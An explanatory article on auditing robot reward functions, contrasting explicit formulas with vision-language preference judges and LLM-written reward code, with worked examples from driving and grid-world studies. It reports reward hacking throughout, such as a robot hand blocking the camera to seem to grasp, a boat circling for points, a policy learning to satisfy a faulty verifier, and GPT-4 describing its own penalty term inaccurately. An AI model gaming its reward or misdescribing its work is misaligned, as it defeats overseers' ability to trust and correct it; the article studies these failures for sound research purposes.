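# What auditability is lost when robot objectives move from explicit features to model judgement

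## What a reward function is and what it means to audit one

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. A robot attempts a task, a rule called the reward function gives the attempt a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the robot's controller so that later attempts score higher. Training pushes the robot towards whatever the reward function scores highly, including behaviour its designers never had in mind, so the reward function is the closest thing the robot has to a statement of its objective.

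For a long time engineers built a new reward function for each task, often as a short formula over measured quantities such as the distance from gripper to target. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that instead use a reusable evaluator, a large pretrained model that receives images of the robot and a description of the task and returns a judgement. Without one, a robot that can attempt hundreds of tasks would need hundreds of formulas, and some goals, such as a neatly folded shirt, are hard to write as a formula. Auditing a reward function means finding out what it rewards, preferably before a robot has learned from it. The method depends heavily on the kind of reward function, because anyone who knows a little algebra can read a formula, but nobody can read a large neural network that way.

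### Policies, trajectories and returns

Researchers call the trained controller a policy. In each situation, or state, it picks an action or gives a probability to each possible action. One attempt at the task leaves a trajectory, which is the record of states and actions in order, or a video of them. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it in the usual way:

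G = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its average return, which training tries to increase.

Because rewards are summed, small repeated rewards can outweigh a large single one. With γ = 1, a reward of 0.1 that the robot can collect at each of 200 steps is worth 20 in total, twice as much as a single reward of 10 for finishing the job.

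An explicit reward is one that somebody has written as a formula or a program. A simple form is the weighted sum:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + …

Each f is a feature, a named quantity that someone can measure. Each w is a weight, which sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this form to score whole trajectories. Explicit rewards need not be sums. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a six-line Python function for teaching a simulated robot to backflip, which multiplies a backward-roll term by the sum of 1, 0.3 times the height, and two smaller corrections. The function took two hours to write and it worked, but the researchers thought the flip was a lot less elegant than one they had got without any formula.

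### Turning verdicts into scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a robot to do a backflip without writing a formula for one. A person watched two short clips of the robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, repeating this about 900 times in less than an hour. A neural network learned a reward that explained those choices, and the policy trained on that reward. The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

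A vision-language model, a large model that can answer questions about pictures or video, can take the person's place and is then called a preference judge. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), such a model labels scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts, a reward network learns from the labels, and the policy trains on the network's rewards. The new policy's attempts then supply the next scenes to label.

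Verdicts of this kind carry no numbers, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each attempt a hidden score r and assumes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the formula from a simpler one, in which each attempt has a positive strength p and A wins with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). Substituting exp(r) for each p and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the formula above. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(winner beats loser). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences between scores.

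The result is a reward model, a network that outputs a number with no readable formula behind it. Only the differences between its scores are meaningful, because adding 100 to every score does not change any of the probabilities. An inspector therefore can't learn anything from a single score of 9.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing reward models on comparisons they did not train on, checking whether their stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and examining the behaviour they lead to.

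### A cup on a shelf

Suppose a robot has to put a full cup on a shelf. Its explicit reward is 10 for placing the cup, minus 0.02 for each newton of peak force, minus 5 if anything spills. In attempt A, the robot presses with 40 newtons and spills nothing. In attempt B, it presses with 15 newtons and spills.

| Term | Attempt A | Attempt B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on shelf | +10 | +10 | 0 |
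| Peak force | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Spill | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Total | 9.2 | 4.7 | +4.5 |

Each part of the gap between A's and B's scores can be traced to a specific feature. A leads by 4.5 points because B lost 5 points for its spill, while A lost half a point more than B for rougher handling.

Now suppose there is no formula, and a vision-language model watches both videos and answers "A is better". That answer agrees with the formula, but also with many other rules, some of them bad. A rule that rewarded pressing hard would pick A, since A pressed harder, and so would a rule that favoured whichever clip came first. If the model picks A in ninety of a hundred answers, Bradley-Terry puts the gap between the scores at about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9). But the scores could be 2.2 and 0 or 102.2 and 100, and the gap does not split into a part for force and a part for spilling. The model's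 answer may also state that B spilled. This is a useful lead, but it is another output of the same network, and an auditor can check it by editing the spill out of the video and asking again.

Six questions cover most of what an inspector would want to know about either version.

| Audit question | The formula | The preference judge |
|---|---|---|
| What is rewarded? | Placement, low peak force and no spill, at known weights | Whatever the model's reading of "better" comes to; only the prompt is open to view |
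| What would an untried behaviour score? | Substitute and see: 200 newtons and no spill gives 10 − 4 = 6 | Unknown until someone films or simulates it and asks |
| What caused a score? | The terms in the sum | No breakdown; altered videos can test one guess at a time |
| What would an edit change? | Raise the force weight to 0.2 and A and B tie at 2; above that, B wins | A reworded prompt could shift any verdict; someone has to re-run old comparisons to find out |
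| What is ignored? | Everything without a term, such as time taken or a cup left upside down | No list exists |
| Does the answer repeat? | Yes, given the same measurements | Perhaps not: random sampling, clip order or a new model version may change it |

In the second row, slamming the cup down at 200 newtons scores 6, while B, which was gentle but spilled, scores 4.7. Under these weights, one spill lowers the score as much as 250 newtons of force. An inspector who has never seen the robot can work that out from the formula and ask whether anyone intended it. Researchers have found serious faults in published driving rewards with arithmetic about this simple.

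The formula does worse on factors it leaves out. An empty cup standing upside down on the shelf gets the full 10 for placement, whereas a model judging from the picture would quite possibly give it a lower score. Anyone can read the formula, but they will notice this omission only if they think of upside-down cups.

The reward in the first row is also readable only down to its features. Something has to measure "cup on shelf", probably a camera and a trained classifier, and that part is opaque. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot whose reward is a readable preference for dirt paths over grass, with a perception system to identify the terrain. The designer never thought of lava. When the robot meets some, the terrain classifier returns a meaningless answer, the formula turns that into an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive in.

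The prompt of a preference judge has roughly the reverse problem, since an auditor can read the words but can't see their effect. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that, for language model instructions in general, one added line can change behaviour a great deal while a long addition can change very little.

### Readable, correct and predictable

It is easy to confuse three separate claims: that we can read a reward, that the reward is right, and that we know what the robot will learn. The best evidence that they are separate comes from a toy world small enough for researchers to calculate the right answer.

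Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience to write a reward for a creature on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim is to keep it from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. A reward in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, which is about as readable as a reward can be. Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted.

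The usual mistake was to rank the four situations by how pleasant they are and forget that rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step. A reward that works in the layout its author had in mind can also fail when food and water are farther apart. When they lay in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% did when they lay in opposite corners.

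A correct reward does not determine what training will produce, either. Booth and colleagues took 107 of these hand-written rewards, all correct in the easier layouts, and trained agents on each with four standard algorithms. With one reward, agents were well fed for 232,055 steps over 5,000 episodes when trained with DDQN, but for only 107 when trained with A2C. Doing well with one algorithm mostly did not make a reward more likely to do well with another. An inspector could not have predicted this from the four numbers in each reward.

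Even a readable reward function can also be hard to evaluate. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same toy world and showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions. When the practitioners had only the formulas and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, they picked the function that trained the better policy 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One complained that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

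The researchers then added a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking. It counts the pairs of trajectories that the reward and the expert put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. The success rate rose to 93% with this score, and to 95% with a chart of the two rankings. However, the sample of eleven people was small, and the "expert" ranking came from the task's own metric, which real projects seldom have. The agreement score uses only the order in which a reward ranks trajectories, so it would work just as well on a network nobody can read. This suggests that part of an audit is still possible without an explicit formula.

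### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The standard example is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The boat instead learned to go in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly (DeepMind, 2020), even though nothing about the reward was hidden.

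Judges are vulnerable to the same problem. In the OpenAI experiments with human evaluators, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers stopped this particular trick by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. Our cup robot could try something similar with either kind of reward, by fooling the placement detector or by holding the cup where it seems to be on the shelf from the camera's angle.

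Skalse and colleagues define the idea formally. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the robot trains on. The pair is hackable if the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot cleaning a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, since it never ranks a worse cleaning above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. They prove that once policies may act at random, no proxy is safe unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that this is a strict standard. If a pair is hackable, some change of policy would raise the proxy reward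 and lower the true one, but training may not lead the robot to make that change.

Training tends to find such steps, and simple arithmetic partly explains why. Suppose one attempt in a thousand fools the cup robot's placement detector. Someone who checks a hundred attempts by hand has about a 10% chance of seeing the exploit. A pool of a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of containing it, and a process that keeps only the highest-scoring attempt will select the exploit if it scores best. Reinforcement learning goes further than selection because it makes the next batch of attempts resemble the highest-scoring attempts from the last. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that strong optimisation drives a policy into kinds of behaviour that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable. *Correlated Proxies*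 (2024) defines the problem as a proxy that tracks the true reward well across ordinary behaviour but stops tracking it once a policy trains on it.

Some errors are harmless. Wahi notes that if a reward overstates every attempt by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the policy has nothing to exploit. The accuracy a reward needs also depends on its use. Liang and colleagues point out that a judge picking the best of several finished attempts only has to rank them correctly, while a reward that shapes a policy throughout training has to stay reliable as the policy optimises against it.

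Reward hacking makes the reward go up, so an inspector can't detect it from a rising reward alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, therefore advises keeping the full trajectory of every attempt and the separate value of each component of the reward. The cup formula has three such components, but the preference judge has none, so an inspector of the judge would have only the trajectories.

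*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the reward curve alone reveals little about correctness. In its experiments, a small network learned to give answers that an imperfect checker accepted. The acceptance rate rose throughout training, but so did the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and eventually the number of correct answers began to fall. The same training record was consistent with quite different histories of correctness, depending on which accepted answers were assumed to be right. Only an independent outcome measure, a record of what happened that the reward does not use, could distinguish between those histories. The more of the wrong answers the audits covered, the less hacking remained at the end of training.

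## Hand-written driving rewards checked on paper

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest demonstration of what an inspector can do with an explicit reward. Knox and colleagues collected reward functions from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue. For ten of the 19, they tried to establish exactly how the reward worked, mostly by writing to the authors. They then applied eight checks, most of which need only the formula, some arithmetic and a few assumptions about a typical drive. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

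### Hints mixed in with the goal

If a designer rewarded a car only for arriving safely, an untrained car would almost never get a reward to learn from, because it almost never arrives. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Researchers call this reward shaping. It can speed up learning, but the added rewards also count towards the return, so the policy with the highest return may not be the one that best achieves the goal.

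The first check is for shaping, which means rewarding a way of getting an outcome instead of the outcome itself. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, and arguably in two more. Some rewards penalized changing lanes or steering away from straight ahead, and one gave a bonus for overtaking. Such hints can be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

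One kind of reward shaping provably preserves the best policy, but none of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping hints from the goal. Only two acknowledged that their rewards were shaped. One of them, about a racing game, reported that its cars missed the best line through the track partly because the reward kept them in the centre.

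### A crash against a parked car

For the second check, the inspector picks two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. They could calculate these returns for nine of the ten rewards they studied closely, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

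The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how this happens. At each step the car receives

R = Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

Here Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms are changes in how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk and the other lane. Suppose the car crashes at 60 km/h, 500 metres into a 1 km route. It gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for being completely wrecked. Progress of 0.02 millimetres is enough to offset the damage penalty. The total is about 501, while a parked car gets 0.

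Five of the nine rewards give the following returns.

| Driving task | Penalty for hitting a car | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, town driving | 0.00002 at most | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, town driving | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
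| Intersection with hidden traffic | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

An inspector can learn very little from the size of the penalty alone. CIRL has the largest penalty in the table, 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, but its reward also adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian cancels the reward from less than two tenths of a second of driving. The intersection reward has a penalty of only 10 points but still ranks the outcomes correctly, because its other terms are small: 1 point for arriving and a loss of 0.01 per step. In the fourth row, most of the gap comes from the parked car, which loses points for being below the desired speed throughout a six-minute time limit.

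One of the seven failures was the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, so a fairer count is perhaps six out of eight. The complete drive scores highest in every row of the table, so none of these rewards would make a crash the best result for a car that could reliably finish. The bad ordering matters when the car can't be sure of finishing.

### How many crashes a trip is worth

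The third check puts a number on that uncertainty. Imagine a car that completes its route with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. At some value of p, called the indifference point, its average return equals that of a parked car:

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying parked returns 0, a successful trip returns 100 and a crash returns −50. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked score the same on average when 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3. A car that crashes on two trips out of three therefore scores as well as one that never moves.

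To compare this with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted it into distance. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) completed trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

On a 10 km route, the invented reward gives (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km per collision, so any car that averages more than 10 km between crashes would score better than a parked one.

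The safety benchmark was based on US crash statistics for drivers aged 16 and 17, combined with an estimate that driving over the legal alcohol limit multiplies the risk by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16–17-year-old. Seven have no threshold because they score even a car that always crashes halfway above one that stays parked. Of the other two, the intersection reward scores driving and staying parked equally at one collision per 0.11 km. The strictest reward, from LeTS-Drive, which steers through crowds, does so at one collision per 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the estimated crash rate for the drunk teenager.

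Readers can also check the auditors' work. Their appendix lists a return of −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but the reward formula gives about −2,342 at the stated speed. The published 1.02 km follows from the second value, whereas the printed one would give 0.2 km. A reader with a calculator can find this error in a few minutes, and it doesn't change the conclusion.

The definition of "parked" makes more difference. LeTS-Drive's reward consists entirely of penalties, including 0.1 for every tenth of a second, and Knox and colleagues penalized the parked car for 120 seconds of waiting. A car that was never switched on would presumably score 0, better than the −31.42 for a perfect drive. So the same formula can appear to encourage reckless driving or to discourage driving at all, depending on the comparison. Knox and colleagues list their assumptions and suggest that readers try others,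 though they expect the overall pattern to hold. With an explicit reward, people who disagree can at least see which number they disagree about.

Low crash penalties also have a practical defence. A car that drives badly and is penalised heavily for each collision may correctly learn not to move, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. The definition of good driving would then stay fixed while the training method changed. They left it to later work to show that this is practical.

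### Loopholes, gaps and double counting

The fourth check is for loopholes, and it does need a trained policy. The inspector takes a drive that includes undesirable behaviour, edits out that behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and calculates both returns. If the original drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers had already noticed them and adjusted their rewards before publication. The racing cars that stuck to the centre of the track are a milder case.

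For the fifth check, the inspector lists everything that matters in a drive and looks for each item in the formula. A reward with a term for progress and none for passenger comfort does not penalize violent braking. This gap is common. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites nine driving publications that left comfort out. But the check can't catch the omission of anything the inspector fails to list, which is the same weakness that let the upside-down cup through.

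The sixth check is for double counting. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, so together they may punish that damage more than anyone intended. The designer has to split them into parts that don't overlap rather than remove one, because the collision penalty also covers injuries to people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear.

Even a simple-looking term can be hard to define. Knox and colleagues considered measuring progress as the fraction of the route covered. Under that measure, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though the researchers would rather use the second. They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that weights come from outside estimates instead of guesswork. For example, the US Department of Transportation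 put the value of a statistical life, used to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million in 2020.

These faults persist. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that the simplest safety term, a single hand-picked penalty for any collision, penalises a slow scrape as much as a high-speed impact with a pedestrian. They add that progress terms based on speed or distance travelled can reward a car for driving away from its destination, and they call for a standard framework for validating rewards before use.

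### Where the weights come from

These audits make explicit rewards look more transparent than they were at publication. The eighth check is whether a paper gives the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten closely studied papers gave all of them thoroughly. Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors for missing details, which the authors did not always know. One author could only say what the discount factor probably was, and another could not say how much simulated time a step represented.

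Details like these can change the result of an audit. The reward with the unknown time step, which was for highway driving, gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second, at which a drive that ends in a crash scores hundreds of points more than not driving. If a step lasted three seconds, the same drive would score slightly below zero. A published formula can therefore leave out part of the objective, which is one reason to document rewards fully. Complete documentation doesn't make a reward good, though, since the only fully described reward, CIRL's, had a very small penalty for hitting pedestrians.

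The seventh check concerns how designers choose their weights. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. An inspector can see that the penalty for a lane change is 0.25 points, but the designers may have chosen that number only because one car, trained with one algorithm, drove acceptably with it. Knox and colleagues accept this kind of tuning when it is confined to a separate shaping term, or when watching the car changes the designer's idea of what good driving is.

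Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To measure the effect of trial and error on rewards, they returned to the small grid world with food and water and tested 5,196 different rewards, training agents on each with several settings of the same algorithm. How the rewards ranked depended heavily on the settings. The correlation between rankings was 0.07 when the discount factor went from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With one reward, agents were well fed for 5,000 to 20,000 steps over a whole training run at a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 steps at 0.8.

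A designer who tunes a reward by watching agents learn is therefore partly fitting it to the algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, as when a model memorises its training data. Their study included 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert tried a reward that produced 138,092 well-fed steps with the DDQN algorithm, then submitted one that produced 1,031.

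Almost all the participants (97%) also added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it. This is one toy problem with an unusually clear right answer, and real projects may differ. Still, it is a reason to be careful about inferring what the designer values from the weights, since some may reflect the learning rate more than those values.

### Treating the formula as evidence

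If designers write rewards that work in the situations they tested, a robot could interpret them that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this as inverse reward design. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants and keeps a range of possible true rewards in mind. Their model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

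P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return in training)

The average is over the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β is how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the written reward.

In the lava example, the training map had no lava, so the written reward would have suited a designer who hates lava as well as one who doesn't care about it. The reward therefore can't show which kind of designer wrote it. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and can take either a five-step shortcut across one square of lava or a nine-step detour. Under the written reward, the shortcut scores −5 and the detour −9, so the shortcut wins. If the true reward also takes off 10 for lava, the shortcut scores −15. A cautious robot compares the worst case for each route, −15 for the shortcut and −9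 for the detour, and takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava much more than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. The robots using inverse reward design had a harder inference problem, because they had to infer a reward on the raw sensor readings from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels.

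A robot this cautious would avoid unfamiliar things even when they were valuable, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the available features, and the original experiments had no human designers. Inspection becomes harder in one respect, because the written formula no longer determines what the robot will do, so an inspector also needs to know the training environments and the range of alternatives.

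*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same uncertainty to help the designer find mistakes before deployment. The software looks for a new driving scene in which the designer's answer would rule out the most candidate rewards. The designer watches how the car behaves there under the current reward and revises the weights.

The researchers tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car merging into the left lane. They counted failures on seven tests, such as collisions and driving off the track, and kept these tests out of the reward to have an independent measure. Rewards designed with the software's scenes led to fewer failures on average than rewards designed with random scenes or with scenes crowded with cars and obstacles. Some of the most revealing scenes looked easy, including one where the car crashed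 on a nearly empty road with just two other cars.

In other scenes, the car narrowly avoided a collision and passed all seven tests, but the experts still judged the driving bad. A fixed list of tests would have missed these scenes. The approach needs a simulator and a realistic supply of scenes, and He and Dragan have no proof that it will find the dangerous ones.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

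The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the agreement score that helped practitioners choose between rewards in the grid world. When there are no ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, all divided by the number of pairs.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a driving reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, whose average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably rank them the other way. The reward and the person agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

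The indifference-point formula reveals the same fault. It gives p = 50/60, or 83%, so the reward accepts a car with a 90% chance of success. The agreement score also depends on which drives people are asked to rank. Without the gamble, the remaining three drives would give a perfect score of 1. Because the score counts every pair equally, a reward that accepts a crash on one trip in ten can still score 0.67, which may seem acceptable.

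In the grid-world study, the score also reduced average workload on a seven-point scale, from 3.19 with the formulas alone to 1.96. Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 varied trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200, so a person may not need to rank many. But someone still has to rank them, and the study's timings didn't include that work.

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preferences between them, and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw the agreement score, updated after every change. Agents trained on those six participants'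 final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower workload.

The groups were tiny, and individual results varied a lot around the averages. The standard error for the group without the score was 0.20, which is about as large as it can be for five success rates averaging 20%. This implies that one participant's reward worked nearly every time and the other four participants' rewards almost never did. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042).

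The score did not save much labour either. Participants with the score changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned the score into a training objective, Soft-TAC, which replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function so that an algorithm can fit a reward model directly to a person's comparisons. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, Soft-TAC matched or beat the usual Bradley-Terry training. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, it was better at reproducing distinct driving styles. After such training, a high agreement score on the same comparisons is no longer independent evidence that the reward is right, so an inspector would need comparisons not used in training.

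## Reward code written by language models

People find reward weights mostly by trial and error, and a language model can do this too. The model receives a description of the task, writes a reward function as a short program, and revises it after learning how a trained robot behaved. This method falls between formulas and model judges because a model chooses the features and weights, but the result is ordinary code with named terms. An inspector can therefore apply the checks that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards.

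### The Eureka loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set out a procedure that many later methods share:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate reward programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each program.
3. The software keeps the program whose policy did best on a fixed measure of task success. It also lists the value of each reward component at intervals during training.
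4. GPT-4 receives the winning program with these statistics and writes 16 revised versions.

The loop runs five times. In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's first program had a single component, which rewarded closeness to that orientation. The statistics showed that this component stayed at about 0.3 for most of training, so GPT-4 kept it unchanged and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The success measure rose from 9.29 to 10.43. On a group of nine tasks, the average score fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 received only the success measure, without the component statistics.

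Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Ma and colleagues call the output "white-box reward code" to contrast it with pretrained models that output only a score, not with the experts' rewards, which were also code.

### Faults a reader can find in the code

Having the code helps only if somebody reads it closely. The new penalty in the robot-hand example is

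penalty = exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) if speed is above 5, otherwise 0

The penalty is largest, close to 1, just above the threshold. It falls to 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and to about 0.00005 at 6, so an object that spins much faster than the limit receives practically no penalty. GPT-4 described this term as a penalty for large angular velocities when it explained the program, so anyone who relied on the explanation would be misled.

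The program also has a variable called "rotation_temp", set to 20, which GPT-4 had described as scaling the rotation reward. GPT-4 wrote the number 20 directly into the formula instead of using the variable, so an inspector who changed the variable would see no effect. The program still did better than the one before it, so a fault in the reward code doesn't imply that the robot will perform badly.

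Similarity to a human-written reward doesn't show how well a generated reward will perform either. Ma and colleagues found that most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards for the same tasks, and that a few with a negative correlation performed much better than the human-written ones.

Checking a longer reward program takes more arithmetic. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) includes a program that GPT-5 wrote for a humanoid robot that has to push a box to a target. It has 12 weighted terms. Eleven of them, for things like posture, hand position and the box's closeness to the target, together give up to 1.1 points per step. The twelfth gives 8 points for delivering the box, which also ends the episode.

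If the robot stops the box just short of the target, it can still collect points for standing behind the box with its hands on it, probably more than half a point per step. After 25 steps it has gained more by waiting than it would have by finishing, and an episode can last 500 steps. The log printed with this example records similar behaviour: the box comes to rest near the target, and the robot leans on it until time runs out. The component names in the log don't match those in the program, so the log presumably belongs to another candidate. Even when the code is readable, an auditor has to check that the records came from that program.

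*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward programs, and explains its results by reading the generated code. The trained policies matched or beat those from expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. In one door-opening task, a generated reward did badly because it had no term for how far the door had moved. Another generated reward left out the expert's last stage, in which the robot steadies the door, and did better than the expert's reward. Both omissions are easy to see in the code, but the second is a fault only if someone needed the door to be steady.

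Text2Reward can also revise a reward program using a person's comments. In one case, a four-legged robot had learned to lie down the wrong way up. A user pointed this out, GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the robot then learned to lie down as the user wanted. The users in these experiments saw a video and a learning curve but no code. This lets people who can't program correct a robot, but they approve the behaviour in the video without checking the reward code that produced it.

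### What repeated revision changes

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is the broadest comparison of these methods. Its benchmark, BIRD, implements 14 published methods in one framework and compares six of them, including Eureka, on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward program. Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, and the sixth trained four policies per search.

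The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as showing the model its earlier attempts or keeping a larger population of candidates. Only four clearly helped, all simple, such as summarising the feedback before passing it on. Performance improved less with each round. The researchers think this is because most of the programs are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly retune the coefficients instead of changing the structure.

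Part of an audit is easier when two versions of a reward have the same terms, because an inspector can compare two short lists of weights and calculate which behaviours change rank. But BIRD's weights may be overfitted in the same way as hand-tuned ones, because each group of tasks used a single learning algorithm with fixed settings.

The number of reward programs is another obstacle to auditing, because a person could read any one of them but not all. The main experiments ran about 1,500 searches, which produced more than 50,000 reward programs, and trained a policy on each.

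### High scores for strange behaviour

To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated how fully each robot had completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked, then compared their ratings with the benchmark's scores.

The clearest failures came from HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Each task's creators wrote a reference reward for it. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The nine were typical in this respect, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, including those for robots with poor scores.

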